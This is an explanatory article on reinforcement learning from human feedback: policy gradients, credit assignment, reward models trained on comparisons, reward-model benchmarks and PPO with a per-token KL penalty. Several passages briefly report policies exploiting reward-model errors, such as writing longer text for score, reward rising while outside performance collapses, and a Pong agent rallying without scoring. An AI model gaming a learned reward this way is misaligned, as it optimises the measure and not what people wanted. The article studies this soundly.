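# Proximal policy optimisation and reinforcement learning from human feedback in language-model post-training

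## Language models as policies, and the problem of a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score any response, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning method that OpenAI published in 2017, was the first algorithm used for this further training at scale. The reward model scores only complete responses, although each response consists of hundreds of small choices. PPO uses another trained network, the value model, to estimate which of those choices helped, and researchers disagree about whether that network is worth having.

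### Tokens, prompts and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program feeds the model a prompt (the user's request), draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The program repeats this with the extended text until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

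The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets them by running the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting them slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model predicts text well but is not yet a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from this mismatch in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A model that has only been pretrained may continue a request for five career ideas with five more requests, because lists of requests also occur on the web.

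Their remedy turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good responses to prompts. Training on roughly 13,000 prompts then raised the probability of the tokens in those responses.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer.
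3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generated its own responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the parameters to raise the scores. No human labelled anything at this stage.

The third stage also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned one. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of one probability distribution from another is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. If the reference model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the model in training gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities.

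### Why people compare instead of demonstrating or marking

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, which limits what supervised fine-tuning can gain from more demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots. Hardly anyone can show a robot with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

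Absolute scores avoid that difficulty, but people do not give them consistently. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found it much easier to get consistent comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with text. In early trials, people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for a number, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Comparing texts is still not easy. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

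It is less clear whether comparisons also train a better reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested this by replacing the human with a program that knew the true reward, then training the reward model on either the program's comparisons or the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither kind of label was consistently better. So the main reason to use comparisons is that people can make them reliably.

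In the 2017 experiments, a learning program controlled a simulated robot or played a game while people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. A reward model learned from their choices, and the program trained against that model while people compared new clips. With 700 human comparisons, the program nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500, it learned a good deal on most of seven Atari games and matched or beat ordinary training on some, though it never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, and less than an hour of their own time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a task for which no one had written a reward function. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, so the differences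 between individual tasks deserve little weight.

One failure in those experiments foreshadowed later problems. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and training against it produced odd behaviour. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. One task was to continue a book passage by 24 tokens in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

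The move to text also changed what the reward model scores. The 2017 reward model scored every time step, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. People judged whole clips, so the reward model had to divide each judgement among the steps. The 2019 reward model gives one score to a prompt and a complete response, which leaves the reinforcement-learning algorithm to divide the credit within the response. Christiano and colleagues had also noticed that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, and judging a complete response is like judging a very long clip.

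### The language model as a policy

Reinforcement learning deals with a learner that finds itself in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and from time to time receives a reward. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out how text generation fits this scheme:

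- The state sₜ is the prefix: the prompt x plus the part of the response written so far.
- The action aₜ is the next token.
- The new state is the old prefix with that token attached.
- The reward is zero at every token except the last, where it equals R(x, y), the reward for the whole response y.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model's next-token probabilities are already a policy, with some 32,000 to 128,000 possible actions at each step. In some ways the setting is simpler than robotics. Adding a token to a text is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from sampling from the policy. There is also usually no reason to discount later rewards, as reinforcement learning often does, because what matters is the finished response. The KL penalty complicates this slightly, because many implementations deduct it at each token, but the score itself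 still arrives only at the end.

### The policy gradient

Training should raise J, the average reward of the responses that the policy π produces. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to move the parameters so that J rises fastest. For a single prompt, with the sums running over every possible response:

∇J = Σ R(x, y) ∇π(y | x)
 = Σ π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)
 = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

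The second line uses the fact that the gradient of a logarithm, ∇ log π, equals ∇π divided by π. That small step makes the method practical. No computer could work through the first sum: with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10¹¹² possible continuations of 24 tokens. The last line is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, and a sample of responses is enough to estimate it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

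∇J = E[ R(x, y) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Ronald Williams published the REINFORCE algorithm in 1992. Its core is to draw a response, find its reward, and raise the log-probability of every token in the response in proportion to that reward, or lower it if the reward is negative.

As it stands the estimate is very noisy. If all the rewards happen to be positive, every sampled response gets a push upwards, the bad ones included, and a bad response loses ground only because better ones get bigger pushes. The standard cure is to subtract a baseline b, roughly the reward one would have expected, and to use R − b as the weight. This leaves the average gradient where it was, because the term that b contributes averages to zero. Summing over all possible next tokens a:

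E[ b ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof works only if b does not depend on the token drawn. But b may depend on the prefix and, as Han and Hu note, on the rewards of other responses drawn independently for the same prompt.

A toy example shows how subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose that a response is a single token, that there are two candidates with probability 0.5 each, and that increasing a single parameter shifts probability from the second to the first. In the usual logistic form, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. Let their rewards be 11 and 10. Without a baseline, a sample gives an estimate of either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5)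 = −5, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 10.5, a sample gives either 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 or (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the average is unchanged and the variance is zero.

The best-known choice of weight goes one step further and uses a separate expectation for each prefix. Write V(s) for the average reward of the finished response when the policy continues from prefix s, and Q(s, a) for the same average once token a has followed s. The advantage of the token is the difference:

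A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For text, the advantage of a token is the change in expected reward that it brings, because adding a token leads to exactly one new prefix and no reward arrives before the end, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) is just V(sₜ₊₁). If half of the continuations from some point in a calculation reach the right answer, and the next token is a wrong digit from which only one in ten recovers, the advantage of that digit is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Over a whole response, the advantages sum to the actual reward minus the reward expected from the prompt alone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the advantage as the weight with the lowest noise in theory, provided one can compute it accurately. That condition matters because nobody can compute V exactly for a real language model.

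### One number for 500 tokens

If a 500-token response scores 0.8, the plain policy gradient multiplies all 500 token gradients by 0.8. If the policy's responses to that prompt average 0.5 and the average is used as a baseline, the multiplier is 0.3. In both cases, the sentence that answered the question gets the same multiplier as the commas and a false statement in the last paragraph. Feedback is called sparse when a single reward follows many actions like this, and deciding how much each token contributed to the reward is the problem of credit assignment.

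The uniform push is right on average. Across enough samples, the false statement will appear more often in low-scoring responses than in high-scoring ones, and the pushes on it will average out to what its advantage would have given. The noisier the pushes are, the more samples this takes. Lambert notes that the noise is worse when most rewards are either 0 or 1, and it probably also grows with the number of tokens that share one reward.

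The number of tokens that share a single score has grown a great deal. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, and software agents in one set-up used about 131,000 over 64 turns. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. In a long agent run, a wrong step at the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it. The survey counts 56 methods for dividing credit better, all from between January 2024 and July 2026, which shows interest in the problem, but it does not rank them.

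The longest of these responses mostly come from training with verifiable rewards, which are computed by checking the answer, for instance against a known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained to imitate human judgements. In *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert stresses that the same policy-gradient algorithms work with both. But the two kinds of reward differ in ways that could change which algorithm does best. A learned score only approximates human opinion, and a policy can exploit its errors, which is why the KL penalty matters so much in RLHF. With verifiable rewards, practitioners often shrink the penalty or drop it. A learned score can also take many values, whereas a check on a mathematical answer usually returns only right or wrong. Much of the recent evidence on credit assignment uses verifiable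 rewards, and a result about proofs or programs may not hold for a 500-token reply scored by a reward model.

Researchers have tried three approaches to the single-score problem. PPO, as OpenAI applied it to language models, trains a value model to predict V at every token, so that each token gets its own advantage. A second approach treats the whole response as one action, compares its reward with a baseline for the prompt, and applies the result to all its tokens. A third assigns credit to individual tokens or steps without a standard value model, for example by having the policy finish the same partial response several times and averaging the rewards.

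The first two are more similar than they sound, because in both the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and only the weights on those terms differ. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training as a "bandit environment", the textbook term for a problem with one action and one reward, but they used a value model that made a prediction at every token.

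## How a reward model learns from comparisons and scores a complete response

The policy gradient requires a number, R(x, y), for every response, but human raters only choose between responses. Turning their choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two are related. Most reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### Turning choices into scores

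Bradley and Terry supposed that every item has a hidden strength, and that the gap between two strengths determines how often people prefer one item to the other. Chess ratings work in much the same way. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x, with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the assumption is:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Nobody observes the scores themselves. Training starts from a network that produces arbitrary ones and adjusts its parameters until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. If a person chose y_w over y_l (w for winning, l for losing), the loss for that comparison is:

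−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is σ(1), or 73%. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses that response and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose the other. Training widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second, in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap, which has a magnitude of 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If people pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, these corrections cancel on average and the gap stays at 1.

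The formula also forces the predicted preferences to be consistent. If response A scores one point higher than B and B scores one point higher than C, then A scores two points higher than C, and the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Adding 100 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same too. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine the absolute level of a score, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Researchers set the level by hand after training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*,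 trained models to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1. Unlike adding a constant, rescaling changes the predictions and affects later training. Doubling every score turns a 73% prediction into 88% and halves the relative weight of the KL penalty.

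### Reading one number at the end

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, that layer turns the network's internal state at each position, a long list of numbers, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, researchers replace this layer with a linear one, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The new layer's weights start out random, while the rest of the network starts with the weights it learned earlier. Stiennon and colleagues started from their fine-tuned summarisation model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size up to 175 billion parameters, partly because training was less stable with a 175-billion-parameter reward model.

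The linear layer can produce a number at every token, and the number at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Only at the end-of-sequence token has the network processed the whole response. Implementations therefore take the score from there and ignore the rest. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation work in the open and printed what a one-billion-parameter reward model produces along the way. These are some of its outputs for a summary of a post about a relationship:

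| Token | Be | en | with | GF | for | … | me | alone | ? | end of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.87 | −4.47 | −5.85 | −4.99 | −7.04 | … | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The summary's score is 0.65, the output at the final token. The training loss uses only that output, so no human judgement bore directly on the other numbers, and they should not be read as marks for individual words such as "for" or for the question mark. Huang and colleagues found that all their reward models gave almost entirely negative values before the end token, for responses from all their policies, including good summaries. The rise over the last few tokens may mean only that the text looks nearly finished. A reward model of this kind therefore does not solve the credit-assignment problem, although PPO's value model often starts as a copy of it.

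Scoring at the end token also leaves some responses without a defined score, because a response cut off at the length limit has no end token. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1. This discourages them only if ordinary responses score well above −1, which is one practical reason to fix the level of the scores.

### Comparisons and the people who make them

The early projects at OpenAI collected choices in three formats. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four continuations and asked for the best, so that a labeller could judge several responses after reading the prompt once. Their loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula to four options, so the probability of the chosen response is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs and released about 65,000 comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to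 each prompt.

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. One reading of the prompt therefore yields many comparisons, but they are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. They then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses. With this change, the reward model processed each response only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved a good deal. They dropped ties, so the loss did not train the model to give equally good responses equal scores.

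The labels are more useful when people agree on them. In the 2019 work, the researchers picked the same best-of-four summary as their hired labellers only 46% of the time, and the same continuation in the sentiment task only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Stiennon and colleagues blamed the low agreement on a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what labellers rewarded. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another (73%). For InstructGPT, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 ones, because guessing between two responses gives 50%.

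Disagreement between labellers limits how accurately any model can predict one person's choice, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which two labellers agree. If labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them will agree 73% of the time, and a perfect model could predict 73% of individual choices. If 84% of labellers favour the same response on every pair, two of them will still agree about 73% of the time, but a perfect model could predict 84% of individual choices.

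### What the first reward models got right and wrong

InstructGPT's reward models came close to the lower of those limits. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this with each group left out in turn. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose comparisons they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by labellers in the group left out. The small gap suggests that the models learned mostly preferences the labellers shared, and little that was particular to individuals.

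Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so at that rate eight times as many comparisons would add only a little over 3%. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8%, which made larger models the better investment, at least where comparisons took thousands of hours of paid labour.

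The same researchers looked for specific weaknesses. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it misreported who did what, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The model also performed fairly well on news articles, which it had never trained on. It matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time.

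The reward model tended to undervalue shorter summaries. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary and also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained on such scores can gain reward by writing more, even if the extra words don't help.

Huang and colleagues' reproduction gave similar accuracies of 63%, 67% and 69% for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy varied widely between batches of comparisons. The smallest model was right 51% of the time on one batch, which is about chance, and 77% on another. Huang and colleagues also tested the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Accuracy did rise with the score gap, but the rates departed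 from the formula, probably in part because the test comparisons came from a much wider mix of models than the training ones. The order of the scores is therefore more reliable than the exact probabilities.

### Benchmarks and reward models that write before they judge

By 2025, researchers were comparing many public reward models on shared tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of which came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. In most of its six areas, a reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and passes if it gives the good one the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, from 2024. The top score in the paper was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2, a model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a score in the way described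 above. It scored only 66.3 on instructions with precise constraints, such as avoiding a particular letter. The paper also revises the older practice of training for a single pass over the data. OpenAI's reward models overfitted after one pass, but eight of the 18 best models that Malik and colleagues trained were trained for two.

Many newer reward models produce text, which is the largest change in design. These generative reward models are language models that keep their ordinary output layer and write out a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that takes exactly two responses, reasons about them at length and then names the better one. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a similar model to imitate good chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts. Averaged over three benchmarks, it beat much larger models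 by up to 4.9%.

Researchers have several ways to turn a comparison of two responses into a reward for one. The simplest, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), uses the log-probability of the token that names the winner as the score. *EnGRICH* (2026) runs a double-elimination tournament among responses to the same prompt and bases the rewards on the results. *RRC* (2026) builds rewards from rankings, using a set of anchor responses for comparison, and reports better policies with more anchors. *CE-RM* (2026) avoids the conversion by training a generative model to score single responses. All of these methods produce one number for a complete response. They need more computation than reading a score off the last token, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines both kinds of model to reduce it.

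Whether a reward model judges better if it writes before scoring seems to depend on its size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models with a scalar output did better than generative models, which write first, at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scalar models gained little even at 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

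### Does accuracy make a reward model useful?

Benchmarks measure how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which change as training goes on. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

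Malik and colleagues tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness in two settings. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly with results (0.87). They then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. Very weak reward models produced weak policies, but benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built on a different base model from the policy. The researchers advise applying the recipe of a good reward model to one's own base model.

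Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain mathematically why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose the policy tends to write three responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 in the correct order. Its accuracy on them is perfect, but after a baseline of 0.50 is subtracted, the best response gets a weight of only 0.01 and training is slow. Multiplying all the scores by 50 would help here, but not if the same reward model spreads its scores widely over responses that the policy hardly ever writes. Training speed depends on the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to gain a fixed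 amount of true reward grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on the time is ten times longer.

The researchers took another reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human preferences, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, all on the same scale. Five had been trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and older ones from a public dataset. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had artificially narrow gaps between scores. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative sign means little, because there were only six models and the researchers built one of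 them to make their point. But the policy did improve more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the less accurate ones. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where gains from a flawed reward model levelled off sooner and the true reward could even fall.

The reward model trained only on the older responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs of those responses but only 59% of pairs written by the policy, and it had the lowest variance of the five. Together with Malik and colleagues' finding about base models, this suggests that a reward model must suit the particular policy it trains, and that a general leaderboard can't show whether it does.

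Some reward-model errors can help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, start from the fact that training pushes a response's probability up or down in proportion to its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 40% of the time and a bad one (0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.25. The push on the excellent response is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, and the push on the mediocre one is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, almost 19 times as large. The policy may therefore keep favouring the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives that response 0 prevents this. Other errors hardly matter, such as those on responses that the policy almost never writes. Shang and colleagues developed accuracy measures that weight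 errors by the harm they do. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. Their proofs assume a simplified policy and a single prompt.

Generative reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two models that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, using each as the judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with RLHF. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

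In a larger study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether reasoning before a verdict gives a better training signal. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels, and used it as the reference. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts, some after writing out their reasoning and others by answering immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies to write stories, the policies trained with immediate-answer judges had the better peak result in seven of eight matched settings. In one comparison with a 4-billion-parameter judge and policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other policy peaked at 961.

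This is a reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy alone, but it is only weak evidence against reasoning. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitating the correct verdict, so the two kinds differed in more than reasoning. The reference judge also answers without reasoning, so it may share quirks with the judges that did better. A follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The policies learned from pairwise verdicts through direct preference optimisation, which needs no numerical reward.

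### One score for many people and many reasons

Even a reward model that predicts choices perfectly may be the wrong target for training. If 70% of people choose one response over another, Bradley–Terry training leads to a score gap of about 0.85. The gap is the same whether everyone found the two close and leaned slightly towards the first, or 70% firmly wanted the first and 30% firmly wanted the second. In both cases, a policy that simply maximises the score will give everyone the first response. Ouyang and colleagues raised this objection to their own work. To save money, they had most comparisons labelled by one person, so the data rarely show where labellers disagreed. They also doubted that the average preference is always the right target, and suggested that the views of labellers from a minority group might deserve more weight for text that mainly affects that group.

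The comparison data also doesn't include labellers' reasons for their choices. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, some labellers apparently checked whether a summary copied sentences from the original, as a quick test of accuracy, but the reward model received only the resulting choice. Labellers' reasons also depend on their instructions. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same person could follow both sets of instructions and rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

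Much of the disagreement between labellers may be noise, which averaging rightly removes. InstructGPT's results support this for its own contractors, since the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% on unfamiliar labellers. However, OpenAI had picked those contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers, and they were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, so their similarity does not show that a wider public would agree.

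Written feedback addresses the problem of mixed reasons more directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that reward models trained on people's comments did better than comparable ones trained only on the correct verdict. *EnGRICH* also uses human critiques to train its reward model, but not to train the policy, which still receives only a number. The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 tests for a narrower fault, arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. The model with the best overall score got 81.2 on this part, and some general-purpose language models used as judges did slightly better.

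When people's preferences really differ, a reward model can take into account whose request it is scoring. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models do this. Its ranking of models matched their ranking after PPO training better than two rival tests did, but the rank correlation was only 0.37 (1 would be a perfect match). Personal scores also do not help when one response affects many people, or when a company must choose a single behaviour for all its users. Someone then has to decide whose preferences count for more, which cannot be determined from the comparisons.

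## How PPO was adapted to language models

The plain policy gradient needs fresh responses for every update because its formula averages over what the current policy writes, and each update changes the policy slightly. A language model samples slowly, one token at a time, so using each batch more than once saves time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO to allow this reuse in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They had found that taking several ordinary policy-gradient steps on the same batch often changed the policy so much that it was ruined.

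### Reusing a batch of samples

PPO alternates between two phases. The current policy, which keeps the name π_old for the rest of the round, produces a batch of samples. PPO then takes several gradient steps on that batch, throws it away and samples again. During the updates, it compares how likely each sampled action is now with how likely it was at the time of sampling:

rₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

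The simplest objective would be the average of rₜAₜ, the ratio times the advantage. Before the first step, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of rₜAₜ is the ordinary policy gradient. On later steps, the ratio corrects for the changed chance of drawing that action, but not for the updated policy reaching different states. For text, an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a response. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that this product is very noisy. For example, five hundred ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 145. PPO instead uses the single-token ratio, which is a good approximation only while the new policy stays close to the old one.

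An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), kept the two close by putting a cap on the average KL divergence between them. This worked, but it was complicated and did not suit some common network designs. PPO replaces the cap with a simpler rule:

L = E[ min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ]

The clip function leaves a ratio alone if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer of those two limits. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy drew it and has 0.30 now, a ratio of 1.5. If its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero and this token stops pushing its own probability up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient keeps pushing the probability down. The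 policy has moved the wrong way on this token, and the objective leaves it free to turn back. The same logic applies in reverse when a ratio falls too low:

| Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.5, gradient lowers the probability |
| 0.7 | 0.7, gradient raises the probability | −0.8, no gradient |

When a token is clipped, it stops contributing to the gradient, but its probability can still change. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can move its probability ratio further outside the clipping range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 finding that clipping does not bound the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

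Schulman and colleagues tested the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With no restraint the average was −0.39, because on one task training ended far below the random policy. Clipping with ε = 0.2 gave 0.82, compared with 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of clipping reached 0.74. So some restraint was essential on these tasks, and clipping worked best. But the policies were tiny networks, with two layers of 64 units, that controlled the joints of simulated bodies, so the results are weak evidence about which restraint is best for a policy that chooses among 50,000 tokens.

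### From robots to text

Ziegler and colleagues used PPO with few changes. They treated each token as a time step and turned off discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant such as 0.99 for every step of delay. At 0.99, the first token of a 500-token response would get credit for less than 1% of the final score.

In PPO's 2017 robotics tests, policies learned from scratch, whereas a language policy starts as a copy of a model that already writes fluently. A randomly initialised network would answer every prompt with gibberish, so there would be no good responses for the reward model to score highly.

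Because the starting model is already good, RLHF adds a KL penalty to keep the policy close to it. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it keeps them within the range of text on which the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

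### Charging the KL penalty token by token

The quantity that RLHF maximises is the score minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

R(x, y) = score(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits into one part per token. PPO deducts each part at the token where it arises and adds the score at the last token:

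rewardₜ = −β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ), plus the score if t is the last token

Take a three-token response with a score of 2.0 and β = 0.1:

| Token | Log-probability ratio | KL part of the reward | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 2.0 | 1.90 |

The policy gives the first token 1.65 (e^0.5) times the probability that the reference model gives it, which incurs a penalty. It gives the second token less probability than the reference model does, which yields a small bonus. On average, such bonuses cannot exceed the penalties, because the average log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative.
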